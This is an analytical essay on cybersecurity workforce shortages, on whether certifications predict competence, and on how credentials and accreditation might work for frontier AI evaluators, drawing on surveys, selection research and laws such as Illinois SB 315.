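People use "shortage" for at least three different problems. The first is unmet need, where an organisation has fewer people than it needs to do the work properly, whether or not it plans to pay for more. The second is unfilled vacancies, where the organisation has funded a post but can't find anyone suitable. *Hackers Wanted* (Libicki, Senty and Pollak, 2014), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes the third, a pay squeeze. Demand jumps, new people take years to train, and employers compete for people who already have the skills, so pay rises quickly.

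These problems have different remedies. It takes money to meet an unmet need, while employers with unfilled vacancies must either find suitable candidates or lower their requirements. A pay squeeze tends to end on its own as high pay draws people in, though this can take years.

The evidence of unmet need is broad but subjective. In 2024, 67% of ISC2's respondents said their organisation was short of cybersecurity staff, and 58% said the shortage put it at significant risk. These people know their own systems, but they also stand to gain from bigger teams, and nobody checked their answers against evidence such as how often understaffed companies were breached. Globally, the top reason they gave for shortages was lack of budget (39%), whereas a year earlier it had been lack of talent. But in ISC2's *2024 Cybersecurity Workforce Survey* (2024), which covers the European Union, 46% said they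 couldn't find enough qualified people, while 27% blamed the budget. And 26% said their organisation didn't pay a competitive wage, which may be why some of the 46% couldn't find anyone.

The usual American source on vacancies is CyberSeek, a joint project of a government education programme, the labour-market data firm Lightcast, and CompTIA, which also sells certifications. CompTIA's *CyberSeek expands cybersecurity workforce data coverage and enhances user experience* (2025) reports that the June 2025 release counted 514,359 job listings from May 2024 to April 2025, 12% more than in the previous twelve months. This is the total advertised over a year, not the number of jobs vacant at one time, although NIST's *New CyberSeek Updates Reveal 57,000 Increase in Cybersecurity Job Openings* (2025) calls the listings "job openings". If each listing stayed up for 30 days, about 42,000 would be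 open on any given day.

NCSES got a similar result by searching job sites in February 2024. It found between 14,000 and 55,000 open cybersecurity posts, depending on the site and the search terms. Even the higher figure is about a ninth of the gap ISC2 had estimated for the United States.

CyberSeek also publishes a supply-demand ratio, which compares available workers with the jobs employers want to fill. The ratio was 74% in the June 2025 release. CyberSeek's *Cybersecurity Supply/Demand Heat Map* put it at 83% in an earlier release. In another earlier release it was 69%, when employers had placed 663,434 listings in a year. WRAL TechWire reported that release as a gap of 466,225 workers. The ratio rises whenever employers advertise fewer jobs, even if no new workers have been trained.

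American employers have been advertising fewer cybersecurity jobs. *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), by the staffing firm CyberSN, counts 235,786 American postings in the first nine months of 2026, the lowest total for those months in the four years it covers. Zorz (2026) points out in *The cyber talent shortage?* that the 26% fall from 2025 overstates the decline because 2025 was unusually strong, and that the fall from 2024 is about 4%. Postings for penetration testers, who break into systems with permission, fell by nearly half from 2025. Their work is the closest in cybersecurity to red teaming an AI model. Postings for AI security engineers more than tripled, but only to about 2,400.

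By contrast, Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* reports that demand for cybersecurity jobs in the G7 economies grew by 9.5% in the six months to March 2026. The two sets of figures cover different periods and countries, so both could be right, and advertisements are a poor measure of hiring anyway. Eric Mann, a former chief information security officer, told Bradbury that recruiters had admitted to him that they advertise nonexistent jobs to make a company look busy. On the other hand, Libicki and colleagues found large organisations filling their needs by training existing employees, and those posts may never be advertised.

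Pay across the cybersecurity profession as a whole shows only weak signs of a shortage. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 20% of respondents had received no rise in the past year, 57% had received between 1% and 9%, and only 20% had received more than 10%. Some of the rises above 10% will have come from promotions or job changes. Hiring was also frozen at 39% of organisations. If employers were competing hard for scarce staff, pay would be rising faster and fewer of them would have frozen hiring.

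The situation may be different at the top of the profession. According to FedScoop, the RAND researchers found that the shortage was mainly of people who can detect the most skilled intruders or find the hidden flaws those intruders use. Their interviews are twelve years old and covered only 14 sources, mostly federal agencies and educational institutions. But the finding fits the later evidence that employers are short of particular skills and have stopped expanding their teams.

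### Beginners who cannot get in

RAND's researchers expected the difficulty to ease as students finished their courses, and they warned that pushing too many people into the profession could leave a surplus of workers with narrow skills. NCSES counted about 25,000 American degrees and certificates in computer security in 2022, 271% more than in 2012, and nearly 259,000 in all subjects that could lead to cybersecurity work. It thought these numbers might be evidence that the country does not lack new workers.

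There are too few first jobs for the newcomers. In 2024, 31% of ISC2's respondents had no entry-level staff on their team, and 15% had nobody with one to three years of experience. Most hiring managers (62%) had open posts but were concentrating on mid-level and advanced people. CyberSN classes only 9.5% of the 2026 postings as entry level. The share is 24% in governance and compliance work but 7% in defence, the largest group of jobs. NCSES's interviewees said employers often want a degree, experience in a related computing job, and certifications or training.

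Part of the reason is that a beginner takes up a team's time before saving any. Someone experienced has to check the work, and the people best able to do that are the ones the team can least spare. A trained beginner can also leave for a better-paid job, and then another employer benefits from the training. Each employer therefore has a reason to leave the training to others, and if they all do, experienced workers become scarce.

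Most people in cybersecurity started in another field. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 56% of respondents had come from general IT, and 36% had taken on security duties in an IT job before moving into a security post. Only 10% had entered through cybersecurity education, although 23% of those aged 21 to 29 had a cybersecurity degree.

Official unemployment figures miss much of the problem. NCSES put unemployment among American cybersecurity workers at 1% to 2%, but it counted only people who had recently held a job in the field, which leaves out graduates who have never had one. Experienced workers can also struggle to find work. Mann applied for 20 posts a week for about nine months, nearly 800 in total. One employer advertised a post at $300,000 and then offered him $162,000 for what turned out to be an infrastructure job with some security added.

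### Lessons for AI evaluation

Anyone who says that AI evaluation is short of people should be able to say who would pay to hire more. METR has the money and offers high salaries, so it has real unfilled vacancies and very likely faces a pay squeeze as well. Its claim of a shortage is therefore better founded than most of ISC2's estimated gap of 4.8 million workers. The tenfold growth that one METR researcher would like is so far an unmet need. Illinois's audit requirement creates paid work, but California's scheme for designating auditors doesn't guarantee any. People who train for the Californian scheme because of a large estimated need could end up in the same position as Winkler's correspondents in 2024.

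ISC2 moved towards this kind of work in October 2026, when it launched a coalition to map careers in AI security. In *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*, ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, told Poireault (2026) that it would be a "vendor-neutral convener". If the coalition publishes a shortage figure, it would help to know how many of the posts are funded.

A headcount would also hide which skills are missing. A better census would record, for each step of an evaluation, how many people have done it on a frontier system and how many funded posts call for it. It would need a strict definition of an evaluator. NCSES could not settle on a single definition of a cybersecurity worker, and its estimates of the American cybersecurity workforce range from 164,000 to 3,492,000. The results would also depend on who was asked. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 44% of professionals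 thought AI skills were in high demand, but only 27% of hiring managers, who fill the posts, were prioritizing them.

Beginners in AI evaluation will probably have to wait for supervision. The few people who can lead an evaluation are also the only ones who can supervise newcomers, and teaching takes time away from tests that may last only ten days. More applicants would not ease their workload, at least at first. Funding supervised junior posts might, because it would compensate organisations for time they now have good reason to spend on their own work.

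### Where the comparison fails

The AI evaluation workforce is thousands of times smaller than the cybersecurity workforce. When a workforce numbers a few hundred, a survey adds little to a list of names, and one new contract or cancelled grant can turn a shortage into a surplus. National pipelines like those governments built for cybersecurity would be far too large.

Frontier AI evaluation also has very few employers. A security analyst who can't find work at a bank can try a hospital, a shop or a ministry, but if METR or a large developer stops hiring, an evaluator may have nowhere else to apply that year. The usual measures of a labour market, such as average pay or the number of job advertisements, mostly reflect the decisions of a few managers in this field.

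AI developers also have less incentive to hire evaluators than companies have to hire security staff. A company with poor security bears much of the damage from a breach, so it has some reason to hire the people it needs. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI system would fall on outsiders, and a developer gains little from paying for an evaluator who might delay its product. Without laws or donors, developers would probably fund an even smaller share of the evaluators needed than companies do of the security staff they need. The number of evaluator jobs therefore depends more on laws and donors, and a single legislative vote could change it suddenly.

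Finally, the work of evaluating frontier AI changes faster than cybersecurity work. RAND's researchers thought that drastic steps to enlarge the cybersecurity profession would take five to ten years to show results. The Illinois audits start much sooner than that, and models are already becoming too capable for the tests to measure. Nobody has ten years of experience in evaluating frontier systems, because the job hasn't existed in its present form for nearly that long. Newcomers may therefore catch up with veterans sooner than in cybersecurity, but the tests they learned to run may be out of date before they find a job. The field is also so small that one university course with a hundred graduates a year could easily produce more beginners than there are junior posts.

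## Whether certifications predict competence

Many employers will not interview a security specialist who lacks the right certification. David Gadd, the director of a cybersecurity recruitment agency, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *You're Hired! The Truth About Certifications in Cybersecurity Careers* that companies get so many applicants that they use certifications as barriers to entry. Large companies often leave the first cut to software that searches for the names of certifications. Gadd says this software can reject someone who has the five years of experience that ISC2 requires for its CISSP certification but has not passed the exam, and no human ever reads the application. The magazine counts more than 470 cybersecurity certifications, excluding those from technology vendors.

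A regulator choosing AI auditors may also require a certification to save time. This improves the choice only if certified people do better work than the people the requirement excludes.

### How much a correlation helps an employer

Predictive validity is the correlation, r, between a score or credential and later job performance. At r = 0, the score or credential gives no information about who will do well, and at r = 1 it ranks candidates perfectly.

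Correlations are hard to judge by eye, so it helps to turn them into hiring results. Suppose half of all candidates would do the job well, and an employer hires the half who score highest on a test. Then, with the arcsine in radians:

share of hires who do well = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| Correlation (r) | Share of hires who do well |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 1 | 100% |

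An employer who hired at random would get 50 good people out of every hundred hired. An employer who used a test that had a correlation of 0.3 with job performance, which is respectable for a selection test, would get 60, and the other 40 would still disappoint.

The formula assumes that test scores and performance follow a bivariate normal distribution. Roughly, each forms a bell curve, and performance rises with the score in a straight line, with the same scatter around the line throughout. The chance that a candidate is in the top half on both is then 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π. Dividing by 1/2, the share of candidates hired, gives the formula. It counts only whether someone is in the top half, so it misses the extra value of a test that identifies the rare red-teamer who finds what nobody else does.

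How well a certification predicts competence also depends on its pass mark. If a test correlates at 0.4 with performance and the employer takes the top half, 63% of hires do well. If 90% of candidates pass and the employer hires from all of them, only 53% do, because the test removes only the bottom tenth. Morris, Spires and colleagues (2024) note in a discussion paper for NICE, an American government programme for cybersecurity education, that most certifications report only a pass or a fail. An employer with five certified applicants therefore can't tell which of them nearly failed.

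### Why predictive validity is hard to measure

Employers see how well people work only after hiring them. Suppose a test correlates at 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and an employer hires the top-scoring half. Among the people hired, the correlation will be only about 0.33, because their scores vary less than the whole group's. Selection researchers call this range restriction. Hiring only certified people is the extreme case, because the employer has no uncertified employees to compare them with.

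People who seek certifications differ from people who don't. They may be more ambitious, or work for a company that pays for training, and CISSP holders have years of experience as well as having passed an exam. Which of these explains why certified people do better may not matter to a recruiter, but it should matter to a legislator, because once a law requires the certification, unmotivated people will get it too, and whatever part of its predictive value came from motivation will disappear.

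Job performance is also hard to measure, because good security work leaves few visible outcomes. A company that nobody has hacked may have excellent staff, or it may have been lucky. Researchers often rely on supervisors' ratings instead, but a supervisor who is impressed by certifications may rate certified staff higher. The work of AI evaluators is hard to judge for the same reason. An evaluator who reports that a model lacks a dangerous ability may not find out for months, if ever, that a better evaluator would have found it.

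The small number of evaluators makes these problems worse. A study needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 at the usual significance level. For a correlation of 0.1, it needs about 780, which is probably more people than work on frontier AI evaluation outside the companies.

### What happens when researchers set the same task to everyone

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same task and scoring the results. Few have done so in cybersecurity, and the existing studies provide more evidence about education and experience than about certification.

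For the Berkeley dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, researchers hired 30 developers to read the code of a small web application and report its security flaws. The application had seven known flaws of three common types, and nobody found them all. The developers' performance varied widely but did not correlate with experience or education. Those who reported more real flaws also reported more false ones, so the variation may partly reflect how readily they reported something as a flaw.

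This is weaker evidence against credentials than it looks, because a study of 30 people has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. The results do rule out a relationship strong enough to justify excluding everyone with less than five years in the field.

*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018) compared three groups: 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students with three or four years of it, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience. Each person had 90 minutes to rate the severity of 30 real software flaws from short written descriptions. The rating system has seven parts, such as whether an attacker needs physical access to the machine, and the study compared the participants' answers with those of the committee that maintains the system.

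The security students and professionals had odds of error roughly 30% to 60% lower than the untrained students on most parts of the rating. But the professionals clearly outperformed the security students on only one of the seven parts, judging whether an attack needs a user to do something, such as open a file. They may have learned this from watching real users. Most of the variation remained unexplained after accounting for group, the type of flaw and how confident people felt, and Allodi and colleagues concluded that individual characteristics mattered more than formal education or years of experience.

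The task was new to everyone, and it suited people who are good at following written rules. Professionals might have outperformed the other participants on a messier problem. Allodi and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which developers wrote short security programs and only years of programming experience made a significant difference. So experience seems to help most when the new task resembles the old ones, which is not very encouraging for AI evaluation, where the tasks keep changing.

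The most direct evidence on certifications comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), an experiment that had another purpose. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to attack, with permission, a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines, and asked for at least ten hours of work. They scored each valid flaw for its severity and for the skill needed to find and exploit it, and published the certifications that each participant reported.

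Four of the ten participants listed the OSCP, a well-regarded certification for penetration testers. Its exam gives candidates almost 24 hours to break into a simulated network, which is about as close to the job as a certification exam gets. The four scored 68.4, 65.0, 26.4 and 25.4, while the best participant scored 111.4. All four had rated their overall hacking skill at six out of ten, so an employer who looked only at the certification and self-rating could not have chosen between them. Two holders of another red-teaming certification, the CRTO, scored 53.0 and 39.0.

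Ten people are far too few to estimate a correlation. The researchers had picked the participants from a larger pool, partly on their qualifications, so the range of qualifications was already narrow. The scoring rewarded complicated attacks more than an ordinary client would, and the top scorer had studied the network from outside before the official start. All ten found at least one critical flaw, which is consistent with the more modest view that a certification guarantees a minimum level of ability. But the results do show how widely ability can vary above that minimum.

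In an appendix, Lin and colleagues call certifications reliable indicators of competence. They cite a survey in which 97% of IT decision-makers said certified staff add value, along with figures on pay and on which certifications employers want most. This is evidence that employers believe in certifications, but the dispute is over whether that belief is justified. Their own table of scores is better evidence on that question than the surveys.

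*Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?*, a 2013 National Research Council report for the US Department of Homeland Security, argued that cybersecurity was changing too fast for the rigid requirements of a profession. It warned that credentials can give employers "false certainty" about who is best suited to a job. A certification can also be out of date by the time its designers agree on what to test, and it can discourage holders from learning anything beyond the last exam. The report said governments should professionalise an occupation only when its skills and duties are stable and there is credible evidence of a deficiency that professionalising would remedy. The skills and duties of AI evaluators in 2026 are clearly less stable than those of cybersecurity workers were in 2013.

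But the committee had no performance data either. Its instructions included looking at how to assess performance, and the National Research Council explains in the preface that it left the subject out because nobody had raised it at its three workshops. Those workshops were on the quality of the workforce, and the speakers came from employers, universities and certification bodies.

### What certificate holders say

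ISC2's *Cybersecurity Career Accelerator* is much more favourable to certifications. ISC2 surveyed 1,533 people in six countries for it between December 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 67% said their vendor-neutral certifications (those not tied to one company's products) had been very impactful in their careers, and 68% said the same of hands-on work. The effects they reported included more knowledge (70%), more credibility or trust (70%) and higher pay (67%).

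Everyone in the survey held at least one such certification, so it left out people who failed the exam and people who did well in the field without taking it. Of the respondents with jobs, 91% were in managerial roles, so the survey also missed most of those whose certification had not advanced their careers. ISC2 cautions that the findings do not represent cybersecurity professionals in general.

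A broader sample would not fix the problem, because the questions are mostly about careers. If employers filter applicants by certification, holders will get more interviews and better pay even if they are no better at the work. Someone promoted after passing an exam also can't know whether they would have been promoted anyway, and people find it hard to admit that an expensive exam was a waste of time.

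ISC2's online summary, *The Value of Cybersecurity Certifications*, lists job performance among the improvements that respondents reported. The chart of answers in the full survey doesn't include job performance. The closest item is an improved ability to "compete for roles or projects", which 69% reported. The text beside the chart misprints "compete for" as "complete", which may be where the claim about job performance came from.

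Even a direct question about performance would have had limited value, because people are unreliable judges of their own work. Allodi and colleagues mention an experiment on encryption software in which participants with security skills wrote safer code than the others but overestimated its safety. In their own experiment, they printed one randomly chosen answer from each group as an illustration. The student from the untrained group had got every part wrong but reported feeling confident.

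Academic support for certifications can also be weak. For *Cybersecurity Certifications Matter*, James and Callen (2018) interviewed six professionals and six lecturers, all from the researcher's professional network. The two interview questions they report are about how students benefit from links between universities and professionals, and neither mentions certification. Despite the title, they acknowledge there is no consensus on whether certification improves performance at work.

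### Evidence from medicine

The best evidence that certification exams predict competence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare doctors' scores with their patients' death rates. American doctors who finish training in internal medicine usually take a certification exam set by the American Board of Internal Medicine. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) linked the scores of 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors to about 455,000 hospital stays by older patients. Patients whose doctor had scored in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctor had scored in the bottom quarter. Because few patients die that soon, the difference is roughly three fewer deaths per thousand hospital stays. It was smaller after 30 days.

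The programmes that trained these doctors had also rated them, based on years of watching them work, but those ratings did not predict patient deaths. This is a reason to doubt that a supervisor's opinion is a better guide than an exam. It matters for AI evaluation because the field is small and people often hire on the word of someone they know.

Some of the researchers work for the board that sets the exam, so like ISC2, they have an interest in the result. Unlike ISC2, they used outcomes that the doctors did not report themselves. Doctors on hospital wards also have limited choice over which patients they get, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

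A predictive exam is easier to write and validate in medicine than in cybersecurity. The heart fails in much the same way from one year to the next, so an exam stays relevant for longer. Thousands of doctors do similar work, and hospitals record which patients survive. The finding also concerns exam scores, and a hospital that knows only that a doctor is certified can't tell whether the doctor scored in the top quarter or barely passed. The medical evidence shows that a written exam can predict performance in skilled work, so a good one for evaluators may be possible. But this evidence doesn't support any particular certification in cybersecurity or AI.

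### Exams, work samples and experience

Psychologists have spent decades comparing ways of choosing staff. A job knowledge test asks about the facts and methods a job requires. In a work sample, candidates do part of the job. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined the studies that pool this research and concluded that the correlations were considerably lower than psychologists had thought. The table gives some of their revised estimates, and the last column is calculated using the formula above.

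| Selection method | Revised correlation with job performance | Share of hires who do well |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.31 | 60% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, from the American Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), highlights that structured interviews now rank first among predictors of job performance, a place general mental ability had held for most of the past 50 years. Sackett calls the paper the most important of his career.

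The revision concerns the correction for range restriction. Earlier researchers had raised the correlations they observed between test scores and job performance to account for candidates whom employers had rejected. According to Sackett and colleagues, these researchers often applied the same large correction to every study, including many that tested existing employees. Those employees had been hired without the test, so hiring had usually excluded few low scorers and little correction was needed. The revision lowered the estimated correlation for general mental ability from 0.51 to 0.31.

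Other selection researchers object that Sackett and colleagues assume most of the original studies were of existing employees, and in most cases remove the correction. They also object that the new estimates don't allow for the complexity of the job, which matters here because mental ability may predict more in difficult jobs, such as evaluating frontier AI. If the critics are right about the size of the correction, a test of mental ability would give an employer about 67% good hires instead of 60%. The dispute is mainly about that test, and years of experience are not a good guide by either side's figures.

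Exams do better in these results than many security professionals would expect. A job knowledge test does about as well as a work sample, and the gap of two good hires in a hundred is too small to take seriously. But an employer's own job knowledge test covers one particular job, while a certification exam covers a syllabus shared by thousands of people in different jobs. The National Research Council describes proper certification as resting on a study of what predicts success in the job, but Morris and colleagues report that certifying bodies build most exams from market research on which skills are in demand. Such an exam can match demand closely even if no one has checked that high scorers do better work.

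The low figure for experience also counts against certifications that require years in the field, as the CISSP does, though the figure covers all sorts of jobs and measures only how long people had worked before they were hired. Someone with three years of experience evaluating models would presumably be more useful to METR than someone with ten years in another kind of work, but a rule that counts only years would rank the second person higher.

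Practical exams such as the OSCP are meant to give a certification the advantages of a work sample. They cost much more than multiple-choice exams, which helps explain why most certifying bodies prefer multiple choice. NICE's catalogue of cybersecurity tasks includes "identify threat tactics and methodologies", and Morris and colleagues work through what it would take to test this task properly. Candidates might explore a simulated network, look for signs of an attack and write a report. Someone has to build the network, decide how much each part of the answer is worth, confirm that candidates did their own work, and check that two examiners would give the same mark. The task is one of nearly 30 in the same job.

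### Leaked exams

A well-designed exam can also lose its value if candidates memorise the answers. One professional James and Callen interviewed recalled that people got "paper certs" this way in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and that the certificates reflected little of their ability to do the job.

Practical exams are harder to memorise, but notes on them can still leak. CREST is a British body that certifies penetration testers and accredits the companies that employ them. In August 2020, someone posted folders of notes on its exams to the code-sharing site GitHub. NCC Group, a large British security company, acknowledged that some of its internal training material had leaked, and CREST opened an investigation. This was awkward because buyers of security tests, including government departments, rely on CREST's certifications to decide whom to trust.

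A large employer can build up notes on a certification exam's contents without anyone stealing an exam paper. Each employee who takes the exam remembers a few details, and the next group can study all of them. Practical exams are especially vulnerable because certifying bodies tend to reuse old versions, since each new one requires a new simulated network.

Sharing notes on a test may have only a modest effect on the average holder's competence. On the test with a correlation of 0.4, 63% of those who pass do well. If one pass in five went to someone who would have scored in the bottom half without a colleague's notes, that figure would fall to about 58%. But employers can't tell who had the notes, so every holder comes under suspicion. Candidates from small firms would also be at a disadvantage because they have fewer past candidates to ask.

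### How METR chooses its staff

According to its advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, a job that pays $250,000 to $450,000 a year, METR evaluates applicants "primarily through work tests", usually followed by an in-person trial. The requirements include noticing subtle flaws in a method and making progress on confusing or badly posed questions, but not a degree or certification.

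METR's work tests suit the job because a candidate who does well on a piece of real evaluation work has at least shown that they can do it once. Evaluators often have to notice that a question is a bad one, and an exam with one right answer to each question can't test for that. METR can also change its work tests as models change, without waiting for a committee to agree on a syllabus.

There is no public evidence on how well METR's tests predict performance, and METR would struggle to produce any. Even if all 35 people on its staff in August had taken the same test, and their scores had a correlation of 0.33 with their later work, which is typical for work samples, the result would be barely distinguishable from zero. The observed correlation would probably be even lower, because METR hires only people who do well, which narrows the range of scores. METR's confidence in its tests therefore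 depends on research about other jobs and on its experience with the people it has hired.

Work tests also take up the time of skilled evaluators, who have to set and mark them, and METR is already short of such people. METR can at least mark the tests in-house, whereas a state agency choosing its first AI auditor may have nobody on its staff who could recognise a good answer. The National Research Council thought certifications were most helpful to employers with no expert to assess applicants. Those employers are also the least able to notice when a certified applicant isn't competent.

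## Credentials for AI evaluators and accreditation of their organisations

In other industries, regulators that lack their own experts rely on a chain of checks. A standards body publishes a standard, which is an agreed description of competent work or of a competent organisation. A certifying body examines people against that standard. An accreditor, such as UKAS in Britain, checks the certifying body, and also checks laboratories and audit firms directly. The regulator then accepts the people and organisations that have passed these checks, without examining them itself.

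The standards that matter most here come from ISO and IEC, two international bodies that publish technical standards together.

| Standard | Whose competence it covers | Who that would be in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Bodies that certify people | An examiner of individual evaluators |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | An organisation that runs tests on models |
| ISO/IEC 17043 | Providers of proficiency tests | A body that sets evaluators cases with known answers |
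| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | A firm that checks how a company manages its AI |

A proficiency test checks working evaluators on cases whose right answer the tester knows. An AI management system is a set of policies, roles and procedures. An auditor from a firm that meets ISO/IEC 42006 may be very good at examining these without ever having run a model, so if a law required only an "accredited AI auditor", the wrong person could easily qualify.

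Kalkar and colleagues report that neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify or accredit AI evaluators exist yet. In 2026, people can buy credentials only in related subjects.

### What the credentials on sale examine

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers a certification called Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional. Candidates answer multiple-choice questions on the basics of how AI works, which laws and standards apply to it, and how a company should govern its development and use, so a privacy lawyer could prepare for the exam without testing a model.

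ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers the Advanced in AI Audit certification to people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. The multiple-choice exam covers AI governance and risk, the running of AI systems, and audit tools and techniques. Holders should at least know how to gather evidence and document a finding, which many machine-learning researchers have never had to learn.

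The SecOps Group, a security certification company, offers a practical exam called the Certified AI/ML Pentester. Candidates spend about four hours attacking deliberately vulnerable AI applications, for instance by getting a chatbot to reveal secret information. This is real red teaming, but candidates know there is a flaw to find, whereas the two people who spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system could not be sure of that.

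None of these exams requires a candidate to get the best performance out of a frontier model, arrange a fair comparison with human experts, or decide whether a 186-page argument about risk is sound. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, warns in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that existing credentials across the market "often prove very little".

### What laws and codes require of an evaluator

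Legislators have mostly described a qualified evaluator in a few words and left somebody else to interpret them.

| Measure | What the evaluator must have | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Competence and financial independence from frontier companies | The law names no authority |
| California SB 813 | Expertise, independence and documented methods | Government Operations Agency |
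| Connecticut HB 5222 | Expert leadership | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Ohio HB 628 (bill) | Independence from the AI industry and rigorous methods | Attorney General, who can revoke the licence |
| EU Code of Practice | Expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models, good security | The developer, when it appoints the evaluator |
| White House accord | No definition | The developer |

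Under Illinois's law, the developer that hires an auditor is the first to judge whether the auditor is competent. California's test is stricter, but an official can confirm that an applicant has documented its methods without knowing whether they work.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), Europe's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires outside evaluation in most cases, although dropping it was discussed during drafting. The Code exempts developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. This gives them an incentive to read "qualified" strictly, because a stricter reading makes it easier to end up without an outside evaluator. A public list of accredited evaluators would make it harder to claim that nobody qualified is available.

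Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise under the White House accord with assessments of very different rigour, because the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires. Her company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but she also acknowledges that neither a technical evaluator nor an assurance professional is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

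### Proposals for a stricter system

Brundage and colleagues would certify individuals first. A foundation certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and holders could add endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity, alignment or capability evaluation. An organisation could then earn accreditation through its certified staff and its quality controls. People without a certificate could still do technical work on an audit, in a limited role. This exception matters a good deal in a field of a few hundred people, since a strict rule would exclude working evaluators before anyone had trained their replacements.

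Specialist endorsements suit the work better than one general certificate, since few people know about both pathogens and AI agents. Kalkar and colleagues apply the same principle to organisations, so a state might approve an IVO to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms but not a company's hacking tools. If no single IVO had all the expertise for a job, several could do it together, with one accountable for the result.

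Kalkar and colleagues are more demanding than Brundage and colleagues about how evaluators prove their skill. Experienced evaluators would take proficiency tests, like those for forensic laboratories, to show that they can design an evaluation, apply a method, interpret the results, and recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion. Where possible, the testers would mix the test cases into ordinary work so that evaluators couldn't tell them from real ones. Kalkar and colleagues also propose a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential modelled on the IAPP's governance certificate. This fits awkwardly with the proficiency tests, because a multiple-choice exam can check whether someone knows the rules on conflicts of interest but does little to show whether they would notice a bad inference in a long risk report.

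The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025 is more cautious. It treats certifying or registering individual professionals as the most promising place to start, ahead of accrediting firms, and it planned a consortium to write a code of ethics and a skills framework first. Starting with the framework is sensible because a certification exam needs an agreed list of skills. But the roadmap covers AI assurance in general, and a skills framework for people who check hiring software would need many additions before it described METR's work.

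Both American proposals also include inspections after a credential is granted. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American public companies. It could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access, and it could withdraw accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues would have an oversight body examine a random selection of engagements, the most consequential ones, and any that drew credible complaints. An IVO whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense.

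### Whether to wait for better methods

Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that accreditation is the infrastructure he would build first. He said clients can't tell who is able to do the work. People's LinkedIn profiles "sound amazing, but have they ever really done any of this?" Without credentials, a large company calls one of the few names it has heard of and overlooks capable newcomers. Brundage and colleagues add that a credential would give people a reason to invest in the skills it covers, and that the examiners could raise the standard over time. Delay is also a problem, because the Illinois audits will begin whether or not anyone has agreed on who is qualified to do them.

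The argument for waiting is that a person can apply a method perfectly and still get a worthless answer. Forensic dentists had a certifying board for decades, and some of its members testified that bite marks matched particular suspects. Their certificates made the testimony more persuasive but not more reliable. In 2016 the American president's science advisers reviewed the research and found that bite-mark comparison fell far short of scientific validity.

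No credential would have helped when METR's hardest tasks failed to put an upper bound on what Mythos 5 could do. Brown himself says that no hard standard exists for "what sufficient testing looks like", so it is difficult to see what an accreditor would check his competitors against.

Kalkar and colleagues take the objection seriously but would not postpone everything. They would separate the criteria that evaluators can already check reliably from those they cannot yet measure reliably. For now, an IVO would have to show technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant subject and sound quality controls. It would be required to use validated methods as they became available, and until then to disclose when it had no reliable method for a question.

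This seems the better course, and it means an early certificate should cover only what examiners can already test: statistics, the handling of confidential material, and the ability to find a serious incident in a pile of transcripts. Examiners cannot test whether someone is able to establish that a model is safe, because nobody knows how to do that reliably. The danger is that a regulator will assume the certificate covers this ability too.

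### Approved scanners and a deliberately flawed shop

For years, the payment-card industry has required shops that take card payments online to pass a quarterly security scan by a company approved by the industry's standards council. To be approved, the scanning company must pay a fee and take a practical exam on a test website, supervised by the council. This entry requirement is tougher than any in the table of laws and codes above.

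Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the approved companies by setting up an online shop with 35 planted security flaws. The shop ran on a free program that real shops use and had a dummy payment system. A remote scan could have found 29 of the flaws, and the industry's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those. The researchers ordered scans from six companies as an ordinary customer would. After each scan, they fixed only what the company insisted on and ordered another, until the shop passed.

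| Scanner | Approved by the council? | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 |
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 |
| Scanner 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 |

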